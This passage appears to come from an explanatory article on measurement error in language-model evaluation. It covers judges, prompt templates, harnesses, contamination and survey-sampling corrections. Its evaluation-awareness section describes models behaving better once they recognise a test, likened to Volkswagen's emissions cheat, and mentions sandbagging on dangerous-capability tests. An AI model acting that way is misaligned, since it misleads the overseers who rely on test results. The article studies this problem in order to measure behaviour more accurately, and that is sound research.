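| Selected items | 0.929 | 0.746 | 1 |

The panel of nine includes a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, so the column for the six current judges is closer to normal practice. With a single current judge, three of the four sets can reach the conventional standard of 0.8, but MT-Bench can't, however many items the evaluator adds.

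The grading method has a larger effect than the number of judges. When Anand replaced his general grading instructions with MT-Bench's own, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for some questions, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two replies is better raised the ceiling to 0.986, though that estimate comes from only 11 systems. In this format, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first than when it came second. An evaluator who always showed a new system first would therefore overstate its win rate by about 4.3 points, compared with the average of both orders. The median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected was 7.0 points, and only 15.9% of the papers he audited controlled the order. Showing each pair in both orders removes this bias but doubles the number of judgements.

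Averaging scores from several judges removes only the errors they don't share. If every judge scores confident answers as though they were accurate, adding more judges with the same bias won't correct the result. In a separate test with open-weight judges, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Six judges from one developer therefore provide less evidence than six independent judges would, and finding the mistakes they all make requires comparing their scores with careful human grading.

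### Wording added by the tester

Evaluators usually insert a user's request into a template, which adds instructions the user didn't write, such as "answer with a single letter", so that a program can read the reply. These additions can strongly affect a model's answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, by Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, cites a 2023 experiment in which small formatting changes moved the accuracy of open models by as much as 76 points on some tasks.

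Such extremes are not typical. In the Total Evaluation Error study, four templates for MMLU gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. The study excluded a fifth template, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of the replies to it broke off before giving an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. A model may therefore appear sensitive to wording because the scoring program failed to find an answer in some of its replies.

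*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five wordings of the same question. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and stereotype, the answer changed at least once. Some of these changes were due to chance. On a smaller set of combinations, the answer changed in 10.5% of cases on average when the question was worded three different ways, and in 6.3% when the same wording was repeated three times. The share of stereotypes that a model endorsed varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

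More prompts in the same template can't average out the effect of that template. Ignoring interactions, the variance of a score from N requests in V templates is

σ²(request)/N + σ²(template)/V.

For a model with an 80% success rate, sampling 1,000 requests contributes 1.3 percentage points to the standard error. If scores also vary between templates with a standard deviation of 4 points, the total standard error with a single template is 4.2 points. Using 10,000 requests with that template reduces it only to 4.0. Dividing the original 1,000 requests among 20 templates reduces it to 1.5 without extra calls to the model, because each request is still used only once.

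Gan and colleagues compared how closely designs like these, each using 200 answers per model, estimated the average over 360 templates. Using one template for all 200 statements gave an average error of 10.63 points, while drawing 200 random combinations of statement and template gave 1.86. Carefully balancing the kinds of template reduced the error only slightly further, to 1.75. The single template also put 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.8% for random combinations.

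The 10.63 points reflect more than changes in wording, because some templates tell the model to answer as a military expert or a sociologist, and others add an indignant or sceptical tone. The figure therefore shows the risk of choosing one framing from a very varied set. The target weights each kind of framing equally, however often it occurs in real use.

Whether to test more items or more templates depends on which vary more. Items accounted for most of the variance on MMLU, so the best plan was to use new questions first and add templates when the pool of 200 questions ran out. With larger testing budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using a single template. Maia Polo and colleagues reduce the amount of testing with a method called PromptEval, which tests a small share of the combinations of items and templates and predicts the rest. It fits a log-odds formula like the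 one in the NIST report, with templates in place of language models. On MMLU, it could estimate the spread of scores over 100 templates with only as much testing as two ordinary runs. The researchers suggest that the lowest 5% of that spread is relevant to users who are inexperienced at writing prompts.

If the company's product adds the same instructions to every request, the company should test with exactly those instructions. Differences in results across other templates then don't matter for what it wants to measure. Testing many templates is useful when the final wording will vary or isn't yet known. Unlike the changes Kim and colleagues made to their coding requests, none of these templates removes information from the task.

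### Differences between the tested system and the product

Most evaluators send their prompts through an API, which lets programs use a model. Chatbot users reach the model through a product that may add hidden instructions, choose between versions of the model, search the web or filter replies. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts from nine benchmarks through both the API and the chatbot to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They opened a new chat for each prompt, turned off memory and personalisation, and submitted the API and chatbot versions within seconds of each other.

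All seven systems scored lower in their chat interfaces than through the API, by an average of 3.4 points and a range of 1.9 to 4.6. Some individual gaps were much larger. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in ChatGPT than through the API. Repeated answers were also slightly less consistent in the chat interfaces.

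The systems' ranking often differed between the API and the interface, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from 12% to 63%. API scores can therefore be used to identify a much better chatbot, but they are a poor guide to small differences.

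Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the products' behaviour through the API. When they added publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions, the average gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the settings that control randomness had no significant effect on accuracy. More reasoning made a difference in only one of the cases they tried, and not enough to explain the general pattern.

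Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the API and the product ran the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from different models. That would matter to an engineer looking for the cause, but API scores are misleading for someone choosing a chatbot either way. The study is less informative about the size of the error in ordinary use, because most of its prompts were exam-style questions and the researchers turned off tools such as web search in ChatGPT and Claude. With search turned on, the products might do better than the plain API on factual questions.

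The company in the example may well build its customer service on the API. In that case, the API is the right connection to test, but the company still has to include the instructions, customer records and tools that the finished service will use.

An agent's test score can depend heavily on its harness, or scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at $19,000. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so it can build on earlier work.

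Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That was 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company had already seen the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

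Both results can be correct, as estimates of different quantities. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same conditions, which suits a comparison between models. The Provider Adapter comes closer to what a customer would get by using OpenAI's own features for long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the 99.9% from the Provider Adapter, and TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison wrongly suggests an improvement of 92 points, when the improvement was 55 points with both models in the Standard harness.

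Harnesses also affect comparisons between models with similar scores. The Total Evaluation Error study reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, using results for 17 models in six harnesses. A model's fit with a particular harness shifted its score with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which alone adds a standard deviation of 4.9 points to the difference between two models in one harness. The published error bars, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. No pair remained separate once the analysis included variation between tasks and harnesses. Adding tasks would not remove the error due to harnesses, but running the models in more harnesses would reduce it.

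### Test items in the training data

Published test prompts often end up in models' training data, a problem known as contamination. A model can then succeed on a prompt by recalling the answer, even if it would fail on a new request of the same kind. If a share c of the prompts were in the training data and this raises the success rate on them by g, the score is too high by c × g. For example, if 20% of the prompts were in the training data and the model gets 95% of them right instead of 80%, the score is 3 percentage points too high. Adding more published prompts does not reduce this bias if the same share of them were in the training data, but adding new, private prompts does.

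The share c is easier to investigate than the gain g. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained much of the question's wording together with the correct answer. A model could have seen those questions, but the results don't show that it did. The search would also have missed closely reworded copies.

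To check whether exposure raised scores, Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions so that the text described key names and terms indirectly. Six models, all fairly old by now, lost 7.0 points on average. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because a question that describes a law instead of naming it may simply be harder. A fair test would compare this loss with the loss on brand-new questions rewritten in the same way. The results are also inconsistent. GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on plain paraphrases, and the paper's breakdown by subject implies an average loss of 11.5 points, not 7.0. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that exposure raised scores by about 4 points, but they calculated this gain instead of measuring it, multiplying accuracy by the share of exposed questions and a fixed factor of 0.4.

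A fixed set can mislead even if it never leaks. If a developer tests many versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. With K equally good versions whose errors are independent, the expected boost is

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ,

where each Z is a standard bell-curve variable and σ is the standard deviation of the error that differs between versions. For K = 27 the first factor is about 2. In the earlier paired comparison on 1,000 prompts, the difference between two models had a standard error of 0.77 points, which corresponds to a σ of 0.54. Picking the best of 27 such versions would add about 1.1 points without any real improvement. Here a larger set does help, because 10,000 prompts would cut the boost to about 0.3.

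*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* cites an analysis which found that 27 private versions of Llama 4 competed on Chatbot Arena before the model's release, and that only the best result became public. The Total Evaluation Error study projects how much such a choice would raise a model's rating on the Arena's Elo scale, given the number of votes a model typically has at launch. With human voters, the expected boost is 10 points, equivalent to winning 51% of votes against an equally good model. If one automated judge with one template replaced the voters, the boost would be 41 points, or 56% of votes. More votes wouldn't reduce it much, because the developer could look for a version that this particular judge scores highly. Averaging over three judges and five templates would cut the boost to 7 points.

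Training a model for the kind of prompt a benchmark contains has a more lasting effect. In the analysis of Chatbot Arena, access to the site's data could raise performance on its prompts by up to 112% without matching gains on other benchmarks. A developer can limit both problems by keeping some prompts secret, using them rarely, and replacing them once they have influenced a decision.

### Evaluation awareness

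Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Even when a request is typical of real use, other details can reveal the test, such as a customer database that contains only three people or a payment tool that returns the same reply every time. If the model behaves differently once it recognises the test, the score describes its behaviour in testing rather than in deployment.

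Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only then, so the laboratory's instruments accurately measured emissions that were lower than those on the road. Volkswagen's engineers built that behaviour deliberately, but a language model could learn to behave better in tests than in deployment without anyone intending it, if training rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests.

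Two separate quantities determine the effect on a score. Let q be the share of test prompts on which the model recognises the test. On those prompts, let f₁ be its failure rate when it does recognise the test, and f₀ the rate it would have had if it had taken them for real requests. Assuming that it never mistakes real users for testers,

bias = q(f₁ − f₀).

Suppose a model answers 2% of customers' prompts dishonestly, but only 0.5% of the prompts it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the test prompts and treats the rest like customers' prompts, the test will record a rate of 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.1%, little more than half the true rate. Using ten times as many prompts would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centred on 1.1%.

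A high rate of awareness is therefore not enough to show that a score is wrong. If recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, f₁ equals f₀ and the bias is zero, even if the model recognises every test. A test can also miss harmful behaviour entirely when the rate is low, for example if the model recognises only one test prompt in 20 but those are the only prompts on which it would otherwise have done something harmful.

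Comparing the prompts that a model recognises as tests with those it doesn't will not show how recognition affects its behaviour, because the two groups differ in other ways. Contrived scenarios are easy to recognise, and testers often write them to elicit misbehaviour. The model could therefore fail more often on the prompts it recognises even if recognising them made it behave better.

A sounder experiment keeps the task the same and changes only the signs of a test. Researchers could replace an obviously invented company name with a realistic one, or tell the model that it is or isn't being tested, and measure how its behaviour changes. With access to the model's internal calculations, they could try to strengthen or suppress its representation of being in a test. But a more realistic scenario may also be more tempting, a model may disbelieve what testers tell it, and changing its internal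 calculations may affect more than that representation.

It is also hard to tell when a model has recognised a test. Evaluators can look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. If they ask the model directly, the question itself may suggest that it is being tested.

The direction of the bias depends on what the test measures. If a model avoids bad behaviour when it recognises a test, it will look safer than it is. In a test of dangerous skills, a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and its score would then be too low. More realistic tests, such as those that replay real conversations, may be harder for a model to recognise, but they don't by themselves show how it behaves when it still recognises the test.

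### Correct answers and useful outcomes

A reply can be correct, and be scored correctly, without helping the user. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reviewed 28 deployments of AI in education, health care, software engineering and law, and found three recurring reasons for the gap between good scores and useful results.

Mondal and Bhardwaj call one problem proxy displacement, in which evaluators measure something convenient in place of what matters. Programming benchmarks, for instance, check whether code passes its tests, but a study they cite found security weaknesses in nearly 40% of the solutions an AI system had generated. Another problem is temporal collapse, in which evaluators treat success at the moment of use as a lasting benefit. A student may finish an exercise with a chatbot's help and be unable to do a similar one alone a week later. A third is distributional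 concealment, in which a good average hides poor results for some group of users. The average may still be an accurate estimate of mean success, so the remedy is to report results for each group separately.

One example is a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

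The review shows several ways good scores can fail to produce useful results, but not how often this happens. Mondal and Bhardwaj argue for a change in evaluation and present cases that illustrate the problem. Some of these cases, including the sepsis model, don't involve generative AI.

They propose measuring utility, which they define as the change in what a person can achieve because of the system:

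utility = capability after using the system − capability before.

The second term can be what the person could do before using the system, or what they could do now without it. In the customer service example, suppose 80% of customers who use the chatbot solve their problem, but 75% would have solved it anyway by reading the help pages. On balance, the chatbot then helps only 5% of them. The company can't learn the 75% figure by grading more replies, because that figure depends on what happens to customers who don't get a reply from the chatbot. It could find out by offering the chatbot to a random half of its customers and asking both halves a week later whether their problem was solved.

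## Correcting an unrepresentative set by sampling and weighting

A developer can correct a coverage error in several ways, which differ mainly in the assumptions they require. Drawing requests at random from real traffic requires the fewest. Reweighting an existing prompt set requires more. If the set has no examples of a kind of request that occurs in deployment, the developer needs either new evidence or a guess about how the model handles such requests.

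### Random samples with known chances of selection

Suppose the customer service company handled 100,000 requests last month, 90,000 of them in short conversations and 10,000 in long ones. It wants a separate result for long conversations, so it grades a random 1% of the requests in short conversations and a random 5% of those in long ones. The model did well on 810 of the 900 requests from short conversations and on 300 of the 500 from long ones. The plain average of these 1,400 results is 79%. This is too low, because long conversations made up 36% of the sample but only 10% of the traffic.

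The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952, corrects this by dividing each result by the chance that its request had of entering the sample. Write N for the number of requests, yᵢ for the result on request i (1 or 0) and πᵢ for its chance of selection. Then

estimate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the sample. Each result from a short conversation counts for 100 requests and each result from a long one for 20, so the estimate is (810 × 100 + 300 × 20)/100,000 = 87%.

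The estimate is unbiased because request i adds yᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ, and adding these up over all N requests gives the true total. This holds as long as πᵢ is known and non-zero for every request, regardless of which requests are hard or why the model fails. If some customers' contracts forbid the company to read their messages, their requests cannot be selected, and the estimate applies only to the other customers.

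In the PRISM demonstration, rejected responses entered the sample about twice as often as chosen ones, and the result was biased only because the analysis ignored that difference. Giving each chosen response about 1.85 times the weight of a rejected one would have removed the bias. A company whose graders see mostly complaints can't make this correction because it doesn't know how likely each conversation was to reach them.

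Kawano and colleagues recommend probability samples for AI evaluation partly because the sample then estimates a definite quantity, the average over an actual list of requests. The randomness comes from drawing the sample, so evaluators don't have to imagine an infinite population of similar questions. If the list covers last month's requests, applying the result to next month's requires assuming that traffic won't change much.

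Some companies already monitor their traffic in this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, that produces daily estimates with confidence intervals. A machine learning model helps set each item's chance of entering the sample, and a language model labels the sampled items. Because these chances are known, setting them poorly makes the estimates noisier without biasing them. Wrong labels would still bias them, so the developers also analysed how sensitive the results are to labelling errors.

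Drawing separate random samples from short and long conversations is an example of stratification. Stratification fixes how many requests come from each group, or stratum, which removes one source of chance variation. In the running example, 60% of traffic is one kind of request, on which the model succeeds 90% of the time, and the rest is another kind, on which it succeeds 65% of the time. A simple random sample of 1,000 requests estimates the overall success rate with a standard error of 1.26 percentage points. A stratified sample with exactly 600 requests of the first kind and 400 of the second reduces that to 1.20. The gain is small because most of the variation is between requests of the same kind.

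Neyman showed that a sample of a given size yields the most precise overall average when the number of draws from each stratum is proportional to its share of the population times the standard deviation of results within it. Here that means 485 requests of the first kind and 515 of the second. Weighting the results to restore the 60/40 mix gives an average with a standard error of 1.17 points. Stratification is more valuable when a company also wants a usable result for a small group that a simple random sample might barely include.

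### Reweighting an existing set to match traffic

Often the company has a prompt set that nobody drew at random, but it knows roughly what its users ask. Suppose 950 of its 1,000 prompts are of the common kind and 50 are of the other. The expected plain average is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.8875.

Post-stratification replaces the set's proportions with those of the population, after the test instead of before it:

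0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.80.

Each common prompt now has a weight of 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 and each of the others a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8. This removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. If the prompts within each kind behave like independent random draws, the variance is

0.60² × 0.09/950 + 0.40² × 0.2275/50 = 0.00076,

so the standard error is about 0.028, compared with 0.013 for 1,000 random requests. The 50 heavily weighted prompts account for 96% of that variance.

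A common survey formula measures the loss of precision from unequal weights by dividing the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. This gives an effective sample size of about 279. The formula assumes that results vary equally in both groups, but they vary more in the heavily weighted group. The weighted score has the same mean squared error as a score from only about 210 random requests. It is still far more accurate than the unweighted score, whose typical error is 8.8 points.

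Weighting doesn't always reduce the error. If the model had succeeded on 85% of the less common prompts, the plain average would have been too high by only 1.75 points. Its typical error would have been 2.0 points, slightly less than the weighted estimate's 2.1 points.

The calculation so far assumes that, within each category, the tested prompts behave like the untested requests. The bias that remains after weighting is

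Σ W_g × (success on tested prompts in category g − success on all requests in category g),

where W_g is the category's share of traffic. Suppose the authors of the 50 prompts chose cases with clear answers, on which the model succeeds 75% of the time instead of 65%. The weighted estimate would then be 4 points too high, and adding prompts selected in the same way would not help. The rewritten coding tasks are a real example, since the benchmark's bug reports contain more information than users' bug reports. Weighting by type of task would leave that difference in place.

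Finer categories make the condition more plausible, but they leave fewer prompts in each category and require more knowledge of the traffic. If the true mix were 50/50 instead of 60/40, the true mean would be 0.775 and the weighted estimate would be 2.5 points too high. Sometimes a company knows the shares of topics and languages but not how they combine. Survey statisticians handle this with calibration, which adjusts the weights until the weighted set matches each known share. This assumes that the unmatched combinations have little effect on the estimate.

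### Bounds when a category is absent

If the set contains no prompts of the second kind, there is nothing to give more weight to, and the company is left with the range given earlier for the overall success rate. Its ends are

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.54 and 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.94.

The range is 40 points wide because 40% of traffic is missing. These worst-case bounds are still enough to support a claim that the model serves more than half of requests well. If only 2% of traffic were missing, the range would be 2 points wide.

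Anyone who wants a narrower range has to bring in an assumption or collect more data:

| What the company assumes or learns about the omitted requests | Success on omitted requests | Success on all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
| The model does no better on them than on covered ones | 0 to 0.90 | 0.54 to 0.90 |
| It does no better, and at most 30 points worse | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.90 |
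| It does within 10 points as well, in either direction | 0.80 to 1 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| It succeeds on 65 of 100 omitted requests drawn at random | 0.56 to 0.74 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

The first four rows treat the 0.90 as exact, while the last gives 95% confidence intervals and assumes 1,000 covered prompts. Of the assumptions, the one in the fourth row gives the narrowest range for all requests, but that range excludes the true value of 0.80 because the assumption is false. The results on covered prompts would not show that it is false. Grading 100 real requests gives an equally narrow range without any assumption about how the model treats unfamiliar requests.

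When comparing two models, the company can calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be to change its decision. Model A leads model B by 2 points on the covered requests, which are 60% of traffic, so they contribute 0.60 × 2 = 1.2 points to A's overall lead. B is therefore better overall if it beats A by more than 1.2/0.40 = 3 points on the omitted requests. If the company has reason to expect B to lead by more than that on those requests, it should not choose A based on the test.

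### Combining human grades with automated predictions

Random sampling of real requests is expensive when people have to grade the replies. An automated judge can grade every reply cheaply, but its errors would bias the average. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small random sample of human grades to correct the judge's average. With fᵢ for the judge's grade and yᵢ for the human one,

estimate = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ + (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ),

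where the first sum covers all N replies and the second covers the n that people graded.

Suppose the judge passes 86% of 20,000 replies. People grade a random 500 of them and find that the judge wrongly passed 40 and wrongly failed 10, so its pass rate was too high by 30/500, or 6 points. The corrected estimate is 80%. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proves that this works for any predictor. If f is the judge's grade and y is the human grade, the expected value of the corrected estimate is E[f] + E[y − f] = E[y], so the judge's bias cancels out.

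The judge makes the estimate more precise because the uncertainty now comes from the judge's errors instead of from all the variation in human grades. Here the variance of y − f is 0.0964, compared with 0.16 for y. The standard error falls from 1.8 points with the 500 human grades alone to 1.4 with the judge, about the same as 830 human grades alone would give.

Survey statisticians were using the same formula in the 1970s and called it the difference estimator. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that PPI and the difference estimator are algebraically identical. In survey work, the prediction typically comes from census or administrative records, while in AI evaluation it often comes from a language model that reads the reply. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a factor λ and matches the generalized regression estimator (GREG) used in surveys. The best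 λ is Cov(y, f)/Var(f), or 0.76 in the example. If the judge is useless, the best λ approaches zero and the estimate uses the human grades alone.

This adjustment matters when predictions are poor. Kawano and colleagues applied PPI and GREG to a random tenth of their benchmark questions. They first predicted each result from whether an older model specialised in mathematics had answered the question correctly. The typical error was 8.2 points for the sample averages, 10.6 for plain PPI and 8.0 for GREG. With a better predictor, the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, both methods reduced the error to 7.4 points.

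Mozer warns about using one correction for groups in which the predictions have different errors. Suppose a judge is too generous to model A by 8 points and to model B by 2, and people grade the same number of replies from each. A shared correction subtracts 5 points from both scores, so it overstates A's lead by 6 points, however many replies people grade. Calculating a separate correction for each model avoids this. A similar problem arises if the provider updates the judge between grading the sample and grading the rest, because errors measured on the old version may not apply to the new one.

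PPI does not correct selection bias. Its proof requires the judge's average error on the human-graded replies to match its average error on all replies, apart from chance differences. This holds when the human-graded replies are a random sample, but may not when they come from a queue of complaints. In the PRISM demonstration, the automated judge's scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by about 5 points, compared with about 28 for people's ratings. Adding the judge's predictions would therefore have removed only about a fifth of the bias.

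### Smoothing estimates for small groups

A company may want a separate success rate for refunds, deliveries and dozens of other subjects, but have only a few graded requests on each. Small-area estimation, which statisticians developed for surveys with few respondents in some districts, makes the estimate for each subject more precise by also using results from the others.

Its standard method, the Fay–Herriot model, first predicts each group's result with a regression fitted across all groups. It then combines the prediction with the group's own estimate:

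smoothed estimate = γ × own estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction, with γ = σ²/(σ² + d).

Here d is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate, and σ² measures how far groups typically differ from the regression's predictions. Suppose the model handled 21 of 30 refund requests well, or 70%, while the regression predicts 82% and σ is 5 points. Then d is 70 squared points, γ is 0.26 and the smoothed estimate is 79%. With the same success rate on 400 requests, the group's own estimate would be more precise, so γ would rise to 0.83 and the smoothed estimate would be 72%.

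Kawano and colleagues (September 2026) combined this method with GREG. They tested it on the benchmark questions and on PRISM, where they estimated the average satisfaction rating for 63 combinations of language model and conversation type. For PRISM, the predictions came from an automated judge and from facts such as the length of a response. The typical errors with a random 10% of results were:

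| Method | Benchmark (percentage points) | PRISM (rating points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| GREG | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| GREG with smoothing | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| GREG with smoothing that favours related groups | 5.9 | 1.7 |

The benchmark column uses the better predictor, the historical difficulty of each question. On PRISM, smoothing reduced the typical error more than doubling the sample to 20% of the ratings, which left plain averages with a typical error of 1.7. The 95% intervals contained the true values about 93% to 96% of the time on both datasets. Smoothing cut the average interval width from 15 rating points to 7 in the quarter of PRISM groups with the least precise sample averages.

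Most of the improvement came from the predictions. Pulling the groups towards their common average alone barely helped on the benchmark. Running the PRISM judge on all 68,371 responses cost about six dollars. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's ratings of single responses, but 0.93 with the averages for whole groups, so a judge that is unreliable on single responses can still show which groups are likely to do badly.

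Smoothing reduces chance errors but introduces some bias. If the model handles refunds unusually badly, smoothing will make that result look closer to normal, which could hide the problem the company most needs to find. The best form of smoothing also differed between the two datasets. Kawano and colleagues choose between methods by fitting each one to part of the sample and checking it against the rest, correcting for chance errors in the part used for checking. On PRISM, this procedure overstated the chosen method's error by 7%, whereas ordinary cross-validation estimated it at four times its actual size.

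Like PPI, smoothing depends on the original sample. If every group's graded requests come from complaints, all the estimates are likely to be too low, and combining them makes them more precise without correcting this bias. The regression can also produce an estimate for a group with no graded requests, but only by assuming that the group follows the same pattern as the others. Kawano and colleagues consider it an open question when such estimates are reliable.

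### Choosing a small subset of a benchmark

Developers also use sampling to save money. Running one language model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, can cost $9,337. Several methods therefore predict the score on the full benchmark from a few dozen questions. These methods typically group questions that earlier models got right or wrong in similar patterns, then choose one from each group.

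*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from a subset of the questions, using 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models for each. When the new models were similar to those used to fit the method, the average score on 50 random questions had an error of 4.8 points, and the best method had an error of 2.7. Little of the improvement came from careful selection of questions, since a random subset with a regression to predict the full score from the results had an error of 2.9 points.

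They then fitted the methods to the weaker half of the models and tested them on the strongest 30%. This is closer to what developers need, since a new model is often better than its predecessors. The random average was about as accurate as before, with an error of 4.6 points, but the error of the method that had previously been best rose to 12.8 points. Its regression had been fitted to the relation between subset scores and full scores among weak models, and that relation did not hold for strong ones.

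Only one method beat the random average overall in this harder test. It predicts the new model's result on every question from earlier models' results, then uses a random sample to correct the predictions, much as PPI does. Its error was 12.6% smaller than the random average's with 50 questions, but only 2.3% smaller with 200. When the predictions are poor, the correction prevents a large bias, but the method then improves precision very little.

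Small subsets are also unreliable for ranking models with similar scores. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) counted a subset as reliable for a given score gap if it ordered two models that far apart the same way as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. No method of choosing 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, was reliable for models less than 3.5 points apart. Selecting questions instead of sampling them at random helped at this size, and a method called Anchor Points performed best. With about 250 questions, random subsets did roughly as well as selected ones, and all the methods could reliably order models 2 points apart.

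Some researchers try to predict a new model's scores without running it on the benchmark at all. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) includes this case, and predicts the score from the model's responses to other tasks and other models' responses to the same task. A correction like PPI's can't be calculated this way, because it needs results from the new model on that task.

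All these methods aim to reproduce the full benchmark's score. If the full set of 950 common and 50 other prompts gives 0.8875, a perfect subset will also give 0.8875, and the company will still overestimate its model's success in deployment by almost 9 percentage points.

### Even coverage and actual frequency

Another approach selects prompts that differ as much as possible in meaning. An embedding model, the kind of neural network that Kaur used to compare texts, gives each prompt a position in a mathematical space. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent and Distinctive*, aim to remove prompts that are close to one another and spread the rest evenly over this space. They argue that a benchmark with many similar chemistry questions gives too much credit to models that are good at chemistry, and they describe a move towards equal shares for each subject as a correction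 of coverage. (Their formal definition connects prompts that are far apart and then selects unconnected ones, which would produce a set of similar prompts, so it appears to contradict this aim.)

Equal shares are right only if users send each kind of request equally often. In the running example, equal weights would give an expected score of 0.775, which is closer to the true 0.80 than the original 0.8875. But for a product where the less common kind is 5% of traffic, the original score would be right and equal weights would give a score 11 points too low. A prompt's position in the embedding space doesn't show how often users send requests like it. If thousands of users ask how to reset a password, near-duplicate prompts reflect real demand, and removing them discards that information.

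Kjorvezir and colleagues tested their method on four benchmarks, using results from 66 models. Repeated selections with different random starting points nearly always ranked the models in almost the same order. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but without deployment results they could not check whether the new rankings were better than the original ones.

An evenly spread set, like others built for coverage, can still help find unfamiliar kinds of failure. To estimate a success rate from it, the company could sort a random sample of its traffic into the same regions of the embedding space and weight each region's success rate by its share of the sample. This is post-stratification with regions as categories, so it works only if the test prompts in each region are about as difficult for the model as the real requests there.

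## Replaying real conversations to forecast behaviour after release

Reweighting only works if the model responds to test prompts as it would to real requests of the same kind. A developer that already runs a chatbot can avoid that assumption by testing a new model on its users' past conversations. The developer cuts each conversation off at a user message, lets the new model write the next reply, and counts how often the reply goes wrong. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method and test it on OpenAI's own releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The paper follows a December 2025 post by three of the same researchers, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, and uses slightly refined versions of that post's categories of misaligned behaviour.

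### The five steps

1. The developer draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
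4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the grading instructions for every kind, and measures how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

The new model X answers messages from the old model Y's conversations. The rate of some failure in those answers, r(X→Y), is the forecast of r(X), the rate of that failure after X's release.

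Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so the test set is a probability sample of past traffic and needs no weights. Long conversations contribute more messages than short ones, which is right for estimating how common a behaviour is across messages. The forecast can still be wrong if future conversations differ from past ones, or if the replay or the graders don't reproduce what happens in the product.

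### The conversations and the missing traffic

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of four models, which reason in writing before they reply.

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
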